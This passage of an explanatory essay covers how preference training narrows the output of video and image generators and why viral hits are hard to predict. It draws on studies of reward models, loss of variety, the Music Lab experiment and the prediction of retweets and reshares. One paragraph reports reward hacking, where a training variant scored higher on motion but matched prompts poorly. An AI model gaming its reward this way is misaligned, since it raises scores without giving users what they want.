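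The team then trained a reward model to predict these judgements by giving each clip a score r. In the basic version, which ignores ties, the probability that people prefer clip A to clip B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. On pairs without ties, the finished reward model matched people's overall preference 73.6% of the time.

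The next stage changes the generator so that its clips score higher, with a penalty, β, for moving away from the original model. For a given prompt, the best trade-off is

p_new(x) = p_old(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of producing clip x before and after, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that 10% of a model's clips are glossy, with a reward of 1, and the rest are plain, with a reward of 0. At β = 1, the glossy share rises to 23%. At β = 0.5 it is 45%, and at β = 0.2 it is 94%. A small preference among raters can thus become nearly uniform output. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same formula to explain why language models lose variety after training on human preferences.

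Liu and colleagues trained on pairs of clips, moving the network's predicted velocities towards the preferred clip and away from the other. On one set of prompts, the reward model scored the new model's clips higher than the original's 91% of the time for visual quality, 81% for motion and 68% for matching the prompt. The same reward model had labelled the training pairs, so it was likely to score the new clips higher, but human judges also preferred them. The total score on VBench, a separate benchmark, rose only from 83.2 to 83.4. A team at Kuaishou, which owns Kling and sells video generation, ran these tests.

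Another version of the training, which allowed larger changes at high noise levels, won 91% of comparisons on motion but only 28% on matching the prompt. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without giving people what they want. Liu and colleagues warn that their reward model can still give clips high scores after people see a marked drop in quality.

### When popular taste narrows the output

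*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much variety the image model FLUX lost when trained to score well on a standard reward model. The training methods included the existing Flow-GRPO and the paper's own D²-Align, which corrects the reward model's bias toward smooth, glossy pictures before using its scores.

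| Measure | Original FLUX | After Flow-GRPO | After D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 0.310 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| Coverage of art styles | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.253 |
| Variety of photographic tone | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.412 |
| Sameness of faces | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Flow-GRPO achieved the highest reward but lost about three quarters of the original model's style coverage. It drew nearly identical faces even when the prompts asked for different people. The D²-Align results suggest that preference training doesn't have to reduce variety, although the same team designed both the method and the test of variety.

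Models trained with the older methods could no longer draw Iron Man or Big Chungus, a meme of a very fat Bugs Bunny. Training on general taste can therefore make a model worse at producing the particular thing an audience would recognise. The experiment covered only still images, so it doesn't show how often this happens in video.

Reward models can also misjudge art. *Position* (2025), a paper on aesthetic training, reports that they gave historically significant artworks far lower scores than AI-generated images. It also found that image models made conventionally beautiful pictures even when explicitly asked for unconventional ones. The same biases would presumably affect surrealist posters and deliberately ugly jokes.

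*Aligning Human Sense* (2026) trains reward models for Wan and two other video models, using ratings on nine scales. Five scales measure how well the clip matches the prompt, and four measure quality, such as motion and aesthetics. None measures whether anyone would share the clip. A platform that also makes video models could train on shares instead, but shares also depend on things the training set can't contain, such as next month's news, which jokes will be stale by then, and the choices of people who haven't seen the clip yet.

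### The same songs, different hits

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested how much other people's choices matter. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs.

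The researchers assigned some participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of bands and songs. The others each entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so the researchers could compare eight histories that began identically, whereas an ordinary cultural market runs only once.

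They defined a song's quality as its share of downloads in the independent group. That share reflects both the song and the group's existing taste. They measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its share between pairs of worlds. If a song had 2% of the downloads in one world, 5% in another and 11% in a third, the differences would be 3, 6 and 9 percentage points, and the average would be 6.

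In all eight worlds, popular songs took a larger share and unpopular ones a smaller share than in the independent group. The worlds also differed from one another more than random halves of the independent group did. The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a randomly ordered grid and then with the songs listed by number of downloads. The second layout made popularity more visible, and both inequality and unpredictability rose.

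Quality still mattered, since the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. In *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (2007), Watts gives the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

A simple model shows how early luck can have this effect. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with probability equal to its current share of downloads. In the long run, any split is as likely as any other, so there is a 40% chance that one song ends up with more than 80%. If 1,000 listeners instead chose independently, each song would nearly always get between 47% and 53%. Music Lab's participants could ignore the counts, so the influence on them was weaker than in this model.

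Salganik and colleagues conclude that no amount of information about the songs or the listeners could remove this kind of unpredictability. The same limit applies to generative models and record companies. A model could learn an audience's average taste perfectly and still be unable to predict which of two equally appealing clips would get the early shares. Music Lab was an artificial market, with few songs and no conversation between participants, but the researchers expected social influence to be stronger outside it.

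### How well anyone can predict spread

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues, including Watts, looked for a limit to how well retweets on Twitter can be predicted. They collected 852 million posts with links to popular English-language websites. Fewer than 3% got retweets from ten or more users. The researchers made predictions using only information available before each post and measured them with R², the share of the variation in retweets that a prediction accounts for.

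| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| The content, including the link's past success | Well below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as number of followers | Nearly 0.2 |
| Also the user's past success | 0.42 |
| Everything, for posts with complete information | 0.48 |

The user's past success alone predicted a post's success almost as well as all the features combined. Martin and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining variation is luck. If success is the sum of skill and luck, and skill accounts for three quarters of the variation, even a perfect model cannot have an R² above 0.75. They also simulated posts spreading through a network of seven million users. Accurate prediction was possible in some of these simulations, but small errors in estimating a post's appeal made the predictions much less accurate.

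The low figure for content may understate its effect. The software had data on a link's website, subject and title, but not on whether the joke was funny. A user's past success may also partly reflect a talent for choosing good material, so the figures for users may include some of the effect of content.

Prediction gets easier once a post has begun to spread. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) studied 150,572 Facebook photos that people had reshared at least five times, and predicted whether each would reach ten reshares. Guessing would be right half the time. A model that used only the photo and caption was right 55.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for one that used only the speed of the early reshares and 79.5% for one that used everything known at the fifth reshare.

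They also compared separate uploads of identical photos. Typically one or a few did very well and the rest got little attention. Given the early reshares, the model could pick the most successful of ten uploads about half the time, compared with 10% by chance. Martin and colleagues object to calling this a prediction of success, since a creator learns from it only that a post will do well tomorrow because it is doing well today. The two sets of results are compatible because the early spread contains information about luck that nobody had when the photo was posted.

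Newer software can examine the video itself. *Engagement Prediction of Short Videos with Large Multimodal Models* (2025) describes earlier work that used 5.3 million YouTube videos and predicted engagement with high accuracy from the content and the channel. But engagement in this research usually means how long people watch, and everyone who sees a clip can watch all of it even if few people see it. In *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), a study of TikTok, the best predictions of individual users' behaviour were right 69.65% of the time, and detailed information about the videos' content helped only modestly.

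Engagement may be easier to predict for some video formats than for others. *Modeling Engagement with Brand and Organizational TikTok Videos Using Machine-Assisted Theory-Ensemble Annotation* (2026) found that comments and shares were relatively easy to predict for visual montages and harder to predict for performances and dances. Several recent AI trends are based on dances. The study covers only videos from brands and organisations, and its comparison of formats is descriptive.

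### Ten hits in a million

If one clip in 100,000 spreads widely and people post a million clips, about ten will spread:

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

If the clips succeed or fail independently, the chance of between 4 and 16 hits is about 96%, and the chance of none is about 0.005%. This calculation does not depend on what the model understands. The audience selects the hits after the model has generated the clips, much as the makers of *Hell Grind* selected their shots.

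Generated hits can look like evidence of insight, partly because most people see the successes and almost none of the failures. *Understanding Virality* (2025) found the usual pattern in 11,000 YouTube Shorts, where a few videos got very high view counts and most got moderate attention. Someone who watched only the top few might credit their makers, or the software, with knowing what the public wanted.

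The same mistake affects lists of what successful clips have in common. Suppose that nine of the ten hits show a famous character. If 90% of the million clips do too, the character made no difference. If only 30% do, clips with a famous character succeeded 21 times as often as the others (9 in 300,000 compared with 1 in 700,000). Ten hits are too few for a precise estimate, and nobody can make even a rough one without counting the failures.

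The selection argument takes the rate of one in 100,000 as given. It cannot explain why the rate would be higher for rapping cats than for lighthouses, and rates do differ. In Cheng and colleagues' data, 11% of the photos posted by pages, such as those of brands and celebrities, reached 100 reshares, compared with 2% of those posted by ordinary users. In Music Lab, the best songs were more likely to succeed than the worst in every world.

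Training can affect these rates. If a model drew Tony Soprano so badly that nobody recognised him, the "Burning Bridges" joke would fail in every version. Better models also make clips cheaper and easier to produce, so people make more attempts. Suppose a new model doubles the success rate to 2 in 100,000 and people post five times as many clips. The number of hits rises from 10 to 100, but the clips' greater appeal accounts for only a factor of two.

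The clips in a trend don't succeed independently. Each "Hotel Lobby" video made the format familiar to more people, which presumably improved the next one's chances. The expected number of hits is still the number of clips multiplied by their average hit rate, but the hits come in clusters, and the rate changes as a joke catches on and then wears out.

### How audiences have responded

Generated video already takes up a large part of some feeds. Constantin (2026), in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, reports that the company Kapwing opened a new TikTok account and classed 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as "AI slop", about three times the rate Kapwing found on YouTube. Kapwing sells video editing software, and its definition includes low-quality compilations with generated scripts and voices, so some of the footage may have been real. The figure also comes from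 a single account with no viewing history, so it is better evidence of what TikTok shows new users than of what they choose to share.

Viewers sometimes lose interest when they learn a clip is generated. Novak (2026), in *This Is the Kind of Video Your Mom Will See*, describes a clip on X of a baby kissing a street performer posing as a statue. It was spreading well until users added a note that it was AI-made, and then its traffic collapsed. Novak argues such clips work only if the event really happened. The example fits his view but can't prove it, because posts on X often fade quickly anyway and nobody ran a matching post without the note.

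Novak's article also describes generated clips that people shared because they looked fake. In one, an elephant with a young man on its back goes off a ramp and performs impossible stunts, and the caption jokes that older people will believe it. The "Hotel Lobby" videos of rapping cats also spread among people who knew they weren't real. A label probably hurts a clip most when its appeal is that something remarkable happened, and much less when its appeal is a joke. A platform could test this by randomly showing or hiding the label on both kinds of clip.

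Copying a clip takes more effort than sharing it, so it is stronger evidence that the clip resonated. From November 2025 to January 2026, people copied a dance from an app that animates photographs of babies. According to The Daily Dot's *Real will always win*, the television personality Lisa Rinna performed it and got more than a million views. A mother who joked that she had saved $1.98 by having her daughter do the dance got 1.5 million views.

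These performers had learned their choreography from a generated video, but many people who enjoyed their dancing were reacting against AI. Commenters praised the dancers for taking the app's job and complained about the energy and water AI uses. One said the algorithm never showed him the AI videos, only the ones making fun of them.
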